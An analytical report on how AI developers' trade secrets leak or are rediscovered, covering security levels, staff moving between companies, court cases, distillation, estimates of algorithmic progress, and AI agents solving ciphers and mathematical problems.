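Levels 1 and 2 are ordinary good practice, and many leading developers may already meet them. Level 3 starts to disrupt daily work. At level 4, nobody can open the most sensitive material alone. Staff have to report their relationships, and the company reviews their social media posts. They can't use AI coding assistants that run on another company's computers. At level 5, staff can't work on the secrets from home or work in more than one of the most secret groups, and the company may need living quarters on the site. The rules have no exceptions, even when a critical system breaks down. All this could take years to set up and might need the government's help.

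The ban on working in several groups could slow a company's own research more than any other rule. AI researchers often need to combine ideas from different areas. Wiener described how secrecy between military projects once led three groups to solve the same equation separately. A company at level 5 might therefore lose months of its own progress in order to delay its rivals by months.

The experts who wanted strong security and those who stressed its expense mostly agreed that it would be very expensive and that it was needed against the strongest attackers. They disagreed about whether the secrets were worth the expense. The study can't settle this, because it collected twenty people's judgments and did not count real leaks. Even for level 5, it claims only that such a system could plausibly stop most of the best-resourced operations.

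### Staff who change jobs

AI companies hire from each other constantly. California, where many of the leading ones are based, does not enforce contracts that stop employees from joining a rival. Companies there rely on trade-secret law instead. Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* reports that lawyers see them using it more often against competitors and former staff. The results so far have been mixed.

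The best-known criminal case is that of Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that prosecutors said he began taking confidential files three years later, while a young Chinese company was trying to recruit him. The files described the chips and software that Google's data centres use to train large models. In January 2026 a jury convicted him of seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. In August the judge threw out the espionage counts because the evidence didn't show that Ding knew or intended that the theft would benefit the Chinese government. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports that the judge found the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble".

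A US court sentenced Ding, a former Google engineer, to one day less than a year in prison and nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Ding is appealing. The sentence may deter others, but it came about four years after the thefts began, too late to keep those files secret.

Companies have found it harder to win against a rival that hires their staff. In September 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI sued OpenAI, alleging that engineers who left to join it had taken confidential information, including source code. A judge dismissed the case for good in June 2026. Reuters' *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) explains that xAI failed to show that OpenAI induced one of these engineers to reveal anything, or that OpenAI's staff knew he might have done so. Information may still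 have leaked, but the ruling means that a company needs evidence of what its rival knew, which it will seldom have.

In a third dispute, which is still open, Apple sued OpenAI in July 2026 over secrets about consumer devices, and OpenAI countersued in November. Inquisitr's *OpenAI countersues Apple, says 400 workers left iPhone maker to join it* (2026) reports OpenAI's complaint that Apple was trying to intimidate employees who might leave. The case is about hardware, not training models, but the 400 workers who OpenAI says left Apple to join it give an idea of how many people can move from one company to another.

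Courts deal best with copied files, because files can be traced. An engineer who remembers that a method failed can save a new employer from trying it without leaving such evidence. A company can still delay the loss by making staff wait before they join a competitor. Business Insider reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind was paying some of its British staff to wait for up to a year after leaving.

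Whether a year's wait is long enough depends on how quickly private knowledge goes out of date. In *How useful is the information you get*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, Buck guesses that joining a leading AI company would teach him about as much as seeing 2.5 months into the future. Company staff he asked gave a similar median answer, though nobody has done a proper survey. If this is roughly right, most of what a departing researcher knows will be public or out of date within a year.

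But the estimate is for a well-connected outsider who wants to make AI safer. A rival that wants to build a model would probably get more out of the details that outsider cares least about, such as the exact mix of training data. The estimate also leaves out skill, which is still valuable after a paper comes out.

Buck doubts that the companies have many lasting secrets, and his examples suggest that they don't always know which of their methods are secret. Staff at Anthropic and OpenAI knew the best balance between a model's size and the amount of its training data before DeepMind published it. He has heard that OpenAI wrongly assumed other companies also knew about the method behind reasoning models. He also hears a lot of gossip about one company from people at another, and researchers occasionally tell him what sound like important trade secrets.

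### Copying an ability without learning the method

A rival that can't obtain a method may still be able to copy its results by distillation. The rival's engineers send questions to a leading model, keep the useful answers and train their own model to give similar ones.

Companies routinely use distillation to make smaller versions of their own models. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026) reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, and found that distilling American models had spread from universities into industry. In a 2024 paper, for example, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train a model from Alibaba. The researchers warned that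 developers who rely too much on distillation could become dependent on other people's breakthroughs.

American companies object to distillation when a competitor does it without permission. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. In June it made a similar accusation against Alibaba. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, from an American group that campaigns for the country's lead in technology, breaks the figures down:

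| Company | Exchanges, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|
| Alibaba | more than 28.8 million |
| MiniMax | more than 13 million |
| Moonshot | more than 3.4 million |
| DeepSeek | more than 150,000 |

SCSP cautions that nobody has independently verified these numbers. They also fit poorly with the idea that Chinese companies succeeded mainly by copying Claude, because DeepSeek, which had matched o1 a year earlier, accounts for less than 1 per cent of the exchanges in the February accusation.

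Judging by a rough calculation, DeepSeek could not have got much from its exchanges. Epoch AI thinks MiniMax may have collected about 100 billion tokens, the pieces of words that models read and write. That is about 7,700 tokens for each of MiniMax's 13 million exchanges. At the same rate, DeepSeek would have collected a little over 1 billion, while Epoch AI says that distilling DeepSeek's own R1 into another model takes around 4 billion. But DeepSeek may also have used accounts that Anthropic missed, or models from other companies.

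Chinese and American officials discussed the matter in Chengdu in July 2026. An American official told Reuters that the Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and said it was open to acting against real theft, but promised nothing specific. Alibaba did not answer Reuters' request for comment on its researchers' use of OpenAI's models. *Closed-model protection call due to anxiety of competition* (2026), a column in the state-owned newspaper China Daily, argued that laboratories in both countries use distillation, that Washington had published no evidence of stolen weights or data, and that American companies were afraid of losing customers.

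The column is right that distillation is common and that the American companies have a commercial interest in stopping it. But distillation doesn't require stealing weights, so the lack of evidence of such theft is irrelevant. The column also ignores the accusation that the companies doing the distilling used fraudulent accounts. The leading American companies treat distillation by competitors as a breach of contract, which is different from both theft and ordinary research.

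### How much distillation helps

An American official told Reuters that Washington considers large-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, saying that engineering, algorithms, data and model design mattered too. Toner told the Senate that distillation clearly helps but is probably not the main reason Chinese companies keep up, and that it can't be used to steal a whole model.

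Epoch AI estimates, from evidence it calls patchy, that distillation might let a developer reach a given level of ability with several times less compute. On one mathematics test, a distilled model did as well as ordinary models trained with more than a hundred times as much compute, but on a set of science questions the saving was only several-fold. A developer that wants one narrow skill can therefore save much more compute than one that wants a good all-round model. In a broader comparison, the open model Olmo 3 beat similar models after training on a sixth as much text, but its training included other improvements, so distillation explains only part of the result.

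Epoch AI cautions that distillation has limits. A small model can't learn to do everything a large one can. On the science questions, distilled versions of R1 with 32 billion and 1.5 billion weights scored 62.1 and 33.8 per cent, against 71.5 for R1 itself. Distilled models may also do better on well-known tests than in real use. And a model usually needs a lot of its own trial-and-error training to reason well in many different situations, so the developer still has to build the systems for that.

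For these reasons Epoch AI doubts that distillation can make up for having a tenth of the leaders' compute, though it may cover a good part of the difference. This guess seems reasonable, but it rests on a handful of models whose savings were measured in different ways. The benefit also fades, because when the original developer releases a better model, the borrower has to distill the new model to keep up. MiniMax reportedly moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within a day of the model's release.

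### What companies still publish

Companies also give know-how away, although the leading American ones do so less than they used to. Unlike the GPT-3 paper, OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, hardware, data and training method, citing competition and safety. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had begun to delay papers on generative AI by six months if it considered them strategically important.

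An embargo still lets researchers get credit eventually, as did the delay that Breit's committee arranged in 1940. But outsiders have rebuilt several withheld AI systems in about six months, so a paper published after an embargo of that length may contain little that the strongest rivals don't already know. The delay would probably affect weaker groups most, because they depend more on published explanations.

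The companies still publish a lot about how their models behave. OpenAI and Anthropic describe the behaviour they want from their models, and Anthropic published test results for its Mythos model about a month after staff began using it. Toner argues that governments mostly need this kind of information, along with the companies' safety arguments and data on how far AI is automating their research, and that very little of it overlaps with trade secrets. She is probably right that it reveals little about methods, but a test result that reveals a new ability also shows rivals that the ability is possible.

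Chinese developers of open-weight models reveal much more. DeepSeek has published several of its own inventions, including a form of reinforcement learning that takes less compute and a design that reduces the memory a model needs while it runs. Anyone who downloads the weights can also work out some of the design from them. Buck notes that these developers still keep some things secret, such as their mix of training data. DeepSeek's well-known figure of $5.6 million for training its V3 model covers only the final run, not the research and experiments before it. Outsiders therefore learn much more about what worked than about what failed.

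Anyone can use what the open developers publish, including the American companies. China Daily's column mentions reports that Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up founded by OpenAI's former chief technology officer, built on DeepSeek's design. Open publication also limits what any one company can achieve by secrecy, because even if nine of the ten developers who know a method keep it secret, the tenth can publish it. That openness may not last, however. Epoch AI observes that Baidu switched to open releases after DeepSeek's success, while Alibaba has been moving towards closed ones and Meta has changed course more than once.

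### What stays open while the product is on sale

A developer has most control over its own papers, code and weights, since it can decide not to release them. It has less control over its staff. Tighter security can reduce the number of people who know a secret, and paid leave can delay them from joining a rival, but neither makes them forget it.

Selling access to a model also reveals know-how. Customers can see what the model can do, so the developer can't hide that it's possible. They can also measure its speed and study its answers, which sometimes reveals part of the design, or use the answers to train their own models. To limit copying, a developer can hide the model's full reasoning, as OpenAI did with o1, and close suspicious accounts. But Toner points out that stricter controls will also catch honest customers, so a company that wants to grow will tolerate some copying.

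The surest way to stop distillation is to keep the model in-house or sell it only to customers the company trusts. But a company that does this can lose customers to competitors, which Buck thinks is why companies now release most models soon after finishing them. He expects this to change if one company gets far ahead, for instance because its own AI speeds up its research. That company could then use its best model privately for months without losing customers, and rivals would have no answers to copy. Its staff would still know how the model worked, but the method would probably stay secret longer if the company told fewer of them.

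## What a withheld training method is worth in computing power

A rival that lacks a company's secret training method can often reach the same result by using more compute. The secret's value then depends on how much extra compute the rival needs and how long the rival takes to get it.

### How researchers measure better methods

Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress by how much less compute a model needs to reach a fixed score. This is difficult because newer models tend to have both better methods and more compute, and either could have raised the score.

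Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, separated the two using about 230 language models from 2012 to 2023. They began with a standard formula for a model's loss, L:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of weights and D the amount of training text. E is the error that would remain however large the model was, and the other letters are constants that researchers estimate from data. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D operations. To represent better methods, the researchers let N and D count for more each year, as if later models were larger and trained on more text than they really were. In their preferred version, the compute needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months, a gain of about 2.7-fold a year, which matches the figure in RAND's report. The 95 per cent interval runs from 4.5 to 14.3 months, or gains of about 6.3-fold to 1.8-fold a year.

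The study also estimated that switching to the transformer cut the compute needed by a factor of about 7 (95 per cent interval 3 to 46), equivalent to nearly two years of progress at the average rate. But the researchers attributed 60 to 95 per cent of the improvement in these models to more compute. They did not count methods that developers apply after the main training, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback.

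A newer estimate is higher. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one capability score, C, using the approach behind Epoch AI's index. They then assumed that

C = k ln F + b

F is the number of operations in training, k is how much a model gains from extra compute when its methods stay the same, and b is the quality of its methods. Comparisons between Llama models of different sizes that Meta had trained in the same way gave an average k of 0.168 across three generations. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed score fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

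That figure is very uncertain. The three generations of Llama gave yearly gains of fivefold, fourfold and twentyfold, and the estimates range from no gain to fiftyfold. When the researchers tracked the models with the best methods for their compute, regardless of score, they found a gain of about ninefold (range 3 to 40). They left out distilled models because some of the compute behind each one went into training the model it learned from.

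Progress may have sped up since then. In November 2026 OpenAI published the loss of 13 of its models after pretraining, the first and main stage of training. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found that one version of this measure had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than between 2022 and 2025. But loss can fall because of extra compute as well as better methods, so methods may not be improving seven times as fast.

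### Gains that appear only in large models

The yearly rates above assume that a method saves the same proportion of compute in small models and large ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training small models with and without various improvements. Most improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two, and all of them together reduced it by less than a factor of ten. Yet the 2024 study's rate implies a reduction of about 22,000-fold in roughly a decade.

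Much of the difference seems to come from improvements that save more as models grow. Compared with an older design called the LSTM, a modern transformer cut the compute needed by a factor of about 8 at one level of loss and 29 at a lower, more demanding one. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated to the compute of 2023 and attributed 88 per cent of the gains they could reconstruct, on a logarithmic scale, to the transformer and a better balance between model size and training data. Their largest model had only 29 million weights, far fewer than any leading model of 2023, so the percentage is rough.

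They also found that improvements overlap. Multiplied together, the separate savings came to 21.7x, but the combined improvements saved only 7.9x. A rival that already has several good methods may therefore lose less by lacking the withheld one than the developer's own tests suggest.

### From a saving to a delay

Suppose that a secret method reduces the compute needed for a given result by a factor g, and that a follower's effective compute grows by a factor r each year. Without the method, the follower needs g times as much effective compute to reach the same level. After t years it has r^t times as much as it started with, so it makes up the difference when r^t = g, which gives

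t = ln g / ln r

This table shows the delay in months:

| Compute saved by the method | r = 3 | r = 5 | r = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| g = 3 | 12 | 8 | 5 |
| g = 10 | 25 | 17 | 10 |

These figures are illustrative calculations from published rates, not forecasts. A follower with a fixed number of chips, whose methods improved at the average rate for 2012 to 2023, would have an r of about 3. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute behind notable models grew 4.1-fold a year, so an r of 5 combines that growth with methods that improve slightly each year. An r of 15 combines it with methods that improve nearly fourfold a year. If methods improved sixfold a year, as the newer estimate suggests, r would be about 25, and the delays would shrink to four months for g = 3 and nine months for g = 10.

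The formula gives the extra time the follower takes to reach a fixed level of capability, not the time it takes to catch up with the leader, who keeps improving. It also applies only if the follower has to wait for its compute to grow. If the secret method cuts the compute needed by a factor of three, a company with spare chips can use three times as many instead, which costs more money but causes hardly any delay.

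The delay will be shorter if the follower gets the method, or an adequate substitute, before its compute has grown enough. OpenAI's o1 is an example of how much compute a method can be worth. The Chinese technology news site 机器之心 reports in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that o1 had almost the same pretraining loss as OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o, so most of o1's improvement probably came from its training in reasoning. The 2025 study by Ho and colleagues gives GPT-4o a capability score of 1.77 and o1 a score of 2.28. With k at 0.168, a developer without the reasoning method would have needed about 21 times as much compute (e^(0.51/0.168)) to match o1's score.

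At r = 15, that would have taken 13 months. DeepSeek matched o1 in four months by finding its own method. The factor of 21 is very rough, since the separate Llama estimates of k put it between 13 and 70, and some of o1's advantage came from spending more compute on each answer. But even the lowest estimate gives a wait of 11 months, so finding a method was much faster than waiting for more compute.

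### When the arithmetic breaks down

Extra compute can't replace some ideas, just as a bigger forge would not have given European smiths the vanadium they lacked. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI trained without the reasoning method, had a clearly better pretraining loss than OpenAI's reasoning model o3. Yet 机器之心 reports that GPT-4.5 scored 137 on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index, while o3 scored 149. A much larger GPT-4.5 might have caught up, but nobody has shown this. Where extra compute can't replace an idea, g is infinite and the secret lasts until somebody learns or rediscovers it.

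The formula also works only if g has a single value, which it doesn't if the saving depends on scale. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example in which a method saves a factor of 1.1 in a training run of 10^20 operations and a factor of 4 in a run of 10^25. At r = 5, withholding it would delay a group doing the smaller run by about three weeks and a company doing the larger one by about ten months. Withholding a method of this sort therefore mostly delays large rivals and does little to stop small groups from building small models.

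A limit on the follower's compute has the opposite effect, making secrecy worth more. If export controls or lack of money keep the follower from adding chips, its effective compute can grow only through better methods. Its r might then fall from 15 to 3, and the delay from a secret that saves a factor of three would rise from 5 months to 12. If its methods didn't improve either, r would be 1 and it would never make up the difference.

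Withholding many methods at once can also reduce r, because followers get part of their yearly improvement from what leaders publish or let slip. If a follower whose r had been 25 gained no new methods, it would have only the 4.1-fold yearly growth in compute, and withholding a method that gives a threefold saving would delay it by nine months instead of four. A real follower would discover some methods itself, so the delay would be between four and nine months.

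### Whether compute or methods matter more

In an April 2026 essay for Epoch AI, Anson Ho, who led both studies that estimated yearly rates, argued that compute matters more than methods. He wrote that a company with a tenth of the leaders' compute probably can't make up the difference by copying their methods. The leaders can also copy smaller companies. Developers need compute to test ideas, too, and use most of what they have for these experiments. MiniMax and Zhipu still spend much more on experiments than on final training runs, so they evidently still need to do research despite copying.

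The published rates give his view some support. If two companies had the same methods but one had a tenth of the other's compute, an r of 25 would put the company with less compute nearly nine months behind. That is about as long as the longest lags anyone measured in 2026, so lack of compute could explain the whole lag without secrecy. But the tenfold difference is in total spending, and the difference between single training runs may be smaller.

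According to 机器之心, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has been the main source of growth in AI capability in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that were the best available at the time, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Kaplan thought a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without ever exceeding that number in a single training run.

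"Most" leaves room for exceptions, and 10^26 operations is still about 25 times Epoch AI's estimate for DeepSeek-R1. In the discussion under *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), the forum commenter Vladimir Nesov guesses that Anthropic's largest models used more than 10^26 operations. He also guesses that the new methods of 2026 increased effective compute about threefold. If so, by the table above, keeping all those methods secret would delay a follower by 5 to 12 months.

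If Ho is right, secrecy does little to hold back a company that is short of chips, because the company would be behind anyway. Secrecy would matter mainly between companies with similar resources, and governments that wanted to slow the spread of AI would do better to control chips. If Kaplan is right, a leaked method could bring the frontier within reach of many more organisations. That worries backslashN, because some proposals for international agreements would let everyone share algorithmic advances. These proposals assume that inspectors could watch every computing cluster big enough to use the advances, but inspectors would have to watch more clusters if dangerous models needed less compute.

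Kaplan's disclosure may itself help followers a little by showing them that methods this efficient exist. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), acknowledged a similar drawback to publishing his company's loss figures, which give competitors a clearer picture of where it stands. He thought the need for shared safety measures outweighed this drawback.

The two views conflict less than they seem to, because Kaplan was explaining why models improve from year to year, while Ho was explaining why some companies are ahead of others. If good methods spread to everyone within months, they could account for most of the improvement over time even if compute accounted for most of the difference between companies.

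Compute also helps to produce the methods. Kaplan himself called it perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which the speed of software progress is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

In this model, a company with ten times the research compute and the same labour progresses about 2.8 times as fast (10^0.45). If its methods improved sixfold in a year, a follower with a tenth of its research compute would improve its own less than twofold. If nothing leaked, the leader's methods would be about three times as efficient as the follower's after a year, even if they had started level. Secrecy would preserve an advantage that the leader's compute had created. The threefold figure is only an example, because the exponents are assumptions.

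Ho and Kaplan would probably still disagree about a follower that suddenly obtained all of a leader's methods. Kaplan's figures suggest that it could train a comparable model if it had about 10^26 operations, far less than a leading company uses for all its research. Ho accepts that a big breakthrough could let such a follower compete, but expects the company with more compute to stay ahead. Both could be right, since the follower might match the leader once and then fall behind again because it couldn't run as many experiments. Falling behind later would do little to help contain a dangerous capability, because a follower needs to reach it only once.

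## AI systems that recover or rediscover knowledge

DeepSeek took four months to find its own method for training a reasoning model, and people did most of the thinking. By autumn 2026, AI models could do much of this kind of searching themselves. Delays measured for human researchers may therefore overstate how long rediscovery will take, at least for problems that a computer can work on without a laboratory.

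### Ciphers that nobody had time for

In 1809 one of Napoleon's generals received a coded briefing on the positions of French and allied troops. Historians had no full reading of it until 2026, when Carter Church, an engineer, gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the only copy he had, a blurry scan from a 1969 French Army journal. The Straits Times' *‘Mixed feelings’* (2026), an AFP report, says the model broke the cipher in six hours and that Church needed to know "very little" about codebreaking or the period. The model both transcribed the marks and broke the code, which would normally take two kinds of specialist (The News International, *AI decodes Napoleon's cipher after 217 years in 6 hours*, 2026).

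Besides Church, people using general-purpose models from OpenAI and Anthropic solved dozens of old ciphers that autumn. Satoshi Tomokiyo, a Japanese patent engineer who keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers, said in October that people had used AI to solve most of them since mid-September.

We can infer little about the cipher's strength from the 217 years it went unsolved. Someone working without digital tools might have broken it in weeks, but historians had more important things to do, and the letter sat ignored in an online archive. Church thought the model's main contribution was persistence. A forgotten technical report or an old trade secret could also be safe only because no expert has spent enough time on it, and it would lose that protection once patient expert work became easy to get.

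Tomokiyo expects some ciphers to resist for years because too little text survives. The mathematician Claude Shannon explained this limit in 1949. A cipher has only one sensible solution once the message is longer than about

U = H / D

The message length needed to identify a cipher's key, U, is H/D letters, where H is the number of bits (yes-or-no choices) needed to specify the key and D is the redundancy of the language, about 3.2 bits a letter in English. A cipher that swaps each letter for another has 26! possible keys, so H is about 88 bits and U is about 28 letters. If the message is shorter, several keys may give readable text, and no amount of computing can show which is right. Ciphers with more complicated keys need longer messages.

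Short ciphers are therefore prone to false solutions. Schneier (2026) reported in *Claude Fable Solves a Historical Cipher* that Claude Fable 5.1 had solved a 370-year-old cipher in 44 minutes. Readers questioned the solution in the comments, and one linked to an attempted refutation. Church, by contrast, had Tomokiyo check his solution.

In *AI labs need to start funding historical research*, the historian Benjamin Breen (2026) describes trying new models on seventeenth-century letters and the history of alchemy. He thinks they do best when experts have already identified the problem, the sources are online and someone can clearly prove an answer right or wrong. Greek fire doesn't meet the last two conditions, because no recipe survives to check a guess against. With a model's help, Europe's swordsmiths might have suspected a trace impurity, but somebody would still have had to analyse the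 steel.

### Two teams and a rumour

Mathematics suits AI models much better, because a computer can check a finished proof. The best-known case concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. For about 90 years nobody knew whether a smooth flow in three dimensions could "blow up", meaning its speed grows without limit in a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems and offered $1 million for the answer. Mathematicians often practise on the Euler equations, which leave out the fluid's internal friction.

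Most recent attempts started from computer simulations. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes how Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, in Madrid, instead combined an infinite series of well-behaved solutions into one that blows up, an approach few others followed. By 2023 they had made this work for a version of the Euler equations in which an outside force pushes the fluid, but the force still had to be made smooth to meet the terms of the prize.

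Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, did this for the Euler equations on 15 August 2026, with a lot of help from AI models. A week later they had a computer-checked proof, and they were making it readable when news of it got out.

According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company heard a rumour on 1 September that somebody had solved two Millennium Prize problems. The rumour and the strength of a new internal model prompted OpenAI to try the model on all the open ones. It assigned separate groups of AI agents to the Navier–Stokes question with and without an outside force. Nearly 100 agents settled the Euler question without a force in about 50 hours. OpenAI then moved agents over from the other prize problems, gave them the Euler result and had another model pass the most useful ideas between groups.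 On 5 September, 88 hours after the start, a group of about 10,000 agents had a proof that Navier–Stokes can blow up under a smooth force.

Buckmaster and Alpöge published their Euler result late on 7 September, sooner than they had wanted, and OpenAI announced its proof 12 hours later.

Buckmaster found OpenAI's use of a smooth force suspicious because he knew of almost nobody else using that approach. He had also been putting his drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant. Live Science's *'Why would you ruin your career?'* quotes him as saying he asked OpenAI whether it had trained the model on those sessions and "did not get an answer". He added that he had not seen the proof, did not know whether OpenAI had used his data, and was not accusing anyone.

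OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw any of the pair's work before it was public. It says the proofs differ significantly, and that the results for the Euler equations also differ because its own does not require an outside force. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads its mathematics research, called the allegations "false and inflammatory". OpenAI first conceded that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products might have helped improve its models, though it thought this unlikely. It has since said that Buckmaster's prompts from the preceding two months could not have influenced the model, according to KDnuggets' *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics' Biggest Problems?* (2026). That period includes the August breakthrough but not all of Buckmaster's work on the problem, which had gone on for most of a year.

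Outsiders can't settle this without OpenAI's records. If OpenAI is right, a rumour, some published papers and a huge amount of computing let it overtake the pair in four days. If the drafts did help, the case is weaker evidence of rediscovery, but it shows that secrets can also leak when a researcher types them into a competitor's product. That would be a good reason for RAND's rule against coding assistants that run on another company's computers.

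### What the rumour was worth

Both sides accept that OpenAI had heard about a breakthrough before it began its search. The rumour was false, because Buckmaster and Alpöge had solved a related problem, not a Millennium Prize problem. OpenAI still paid for the search, acting on a belief about feasibility that the facts did not yet support. Bubeck said the computing cost several million dollars, and OpenAI said a customer would have paid $15 million. A rumour can evidently remove the fear of paying for nothing, as the proof that an atomic bomb was possible did.

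It is hard to say how much time the rumour saved. OpenAI had a new model that was unusually good at mathematics and would probably have tried it on famous problems before long anyway. OpenAI also attempted every open prize problem but announced a solution to only one, so the rumour didn't help equally with all of them. The company learned more about where to put its resources from the agents' own success with the Euler equations than from the rumour.

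A third group was also close. The mathematician Terence Tao (2026) noted that it had, by coincidence, just published a promising candidate for an Euler blowup without an outside force. The group found the candidate with a neural network and otherwise used AI only for secondary tasks such as searching the literature, but it still lacked a rigorous proof. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) reports that on 20 November, Buckmaster and Alpöge had a proof that Navier–Stokes can blow up with no outside force. They used the more usual method of finding a numerical approximation and then showing that it was close to an exact solution. Two quite different ways to a blowup were therefore found within eleven weeks, which would be a problem for anyone relying on keeping one of them secret.

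On the day of OpenAI's announcement, Tao (2026) warned that even a rumour about someone's work can now set off an enormous AI effort to finish the problem first. He thinks good problems have become the scarce resource, and that mathematicians may stop telling each other what they are working on. AI companies have the same incentive to keep quiet. A company that finds a promising line of research would have to hide the question as well as the answer, which is difficult when hundreds of staff know what they are working on. Tao also complains that the companies don't publish their failures, so outsiders can't easily tell which problems are still hard for AI and may waste a lot of computing finding out.

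### Rebuilding what somebody has published

Rivals can also use AI-generated results once they are public, though how quickly depends on the result. Multiplying two n-by-n grids of numbers, called matrices, takes about n^ω steps for large n, and mathematicians have tried for decades to reduce ω. The school method gives 3. In 1969 Volker Strassen showed how to multiply two-by-two matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight, which lowers ω to log₂ 7, or about 2.81. Later work lowered it to just above 2.37. In early October 2026, OpenAI published a method, found by an internal model, that lowers it to 9/4, or 2.25.

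*OpenAI Claims It Has Proved the Exact Limit of Matrix Multiplication* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Rafael Pass then published an independent proof. On 27 October, Amir Shpilka's *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (2026) explained the method and wrote out the algorithm. Within about three weeks, outsiders had mastered a result that had escaped specialists for half a century, but they had OpenAI's paper, so this doesn't measure how long the method would have stayed secret. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) describes a further proof, published by OpenAI on 24 November, that no method can achieve an exponent below 9/4.

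Alpöge used an internal AI model to generate a proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. The proof exists only as an enormous file of computer code, and Tao expects mathematicians to need some time to extract its strategy. The explicit knowledge is complete and available to anyone, but readers can't do much with it until they understand it. Someone who stole a training method in that form might be able to run it but not adapt it to different hardware.

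### Agents that repeat machine-learning research

An AI developer's secrets are harder to rediscover than a proof, because testing a training method requires training runs. Several benchmarks measure how well AI agents handle this requirement.

The best-known test of whether AI agents can reproduce research is OpenAI's *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025). It gave agents 20 recent machine-learning papers and told them to write all the code and reproduce the results without looking at the original code. The researchers, with help from the papers' authors, broke the work into 8,316 small requirements, and a second AI model graded each attempt against them. The best agent, which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged 21 per cent. On three of the papers, people with or studying for doctorates in machine learning reached 41 per cent after 48 hours, compared with 27 per cent for an agent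 using OpenAI's o1. The agent was ahead at first, but the people overtook it after about a day.

*The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka and colleagues, 2025) more closely resembles the situation of a rival who has lost track of a leader. It uses a public contest to train a small version of GPT-2 as fast as possible, in which volunteers had cut the time from 45 minutes to under three. For each of 19 records, an AI agent gets the previous record's code and has to find the next improvement. It may also get a hint, as pseudocode, a description in words or a short paper, much as a rival might get a fragment of a secret. The agents struggled to reproduce the improvements even with detailed hints.

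These results are from models that are well over a year old, and agents have improved a lot since. On CORE-Bench, which supplies the original code and asks agents to run it and reproduce the findings, the best agent completed 21 per cent of the hardest tasks in 2024. Sayash Kapoor, one of the benchmark's creators, reported in December 2025 that Claude Opus 4.5 had reached 95 per cent after he corrected errors in the grading. Reproducing findings with the original code is much easier than rebuilding something from a paper, and rebuilding it from a rumour is harder still.

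OpenAI gave a more recent figure in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026). In October its agents completed without help an estimated 46 per cent of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. Staff presumably choose tasks they think an agent might complete, so the rate for all research tasks of that length is probably lower.

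Even with a 46 per cent chance of success on each task, an agent would complete a project of five such tasks in a row only about 2 per cent of the time if nobody stepped in (0.46^5). If it could make four independent attempts at each task and somebody could recognise a success, the chance would rise to about 64 per cent. The attempts wouldn't really be independent, since an agent that misunderstands a task may do so every time, but the example shows how much depends on being able to tell good work from bad.

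Models are still weak at this. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own research, and none met the standard it expects of employees on any of them. The models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton asked models to choose the better proposal in each of 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals. The best model agreed with the experts' labels 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing and the researchers' estimate of 77 per cent for humans. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November, two newer models scored near chance and one, GPT-6.2 Astra, below it.

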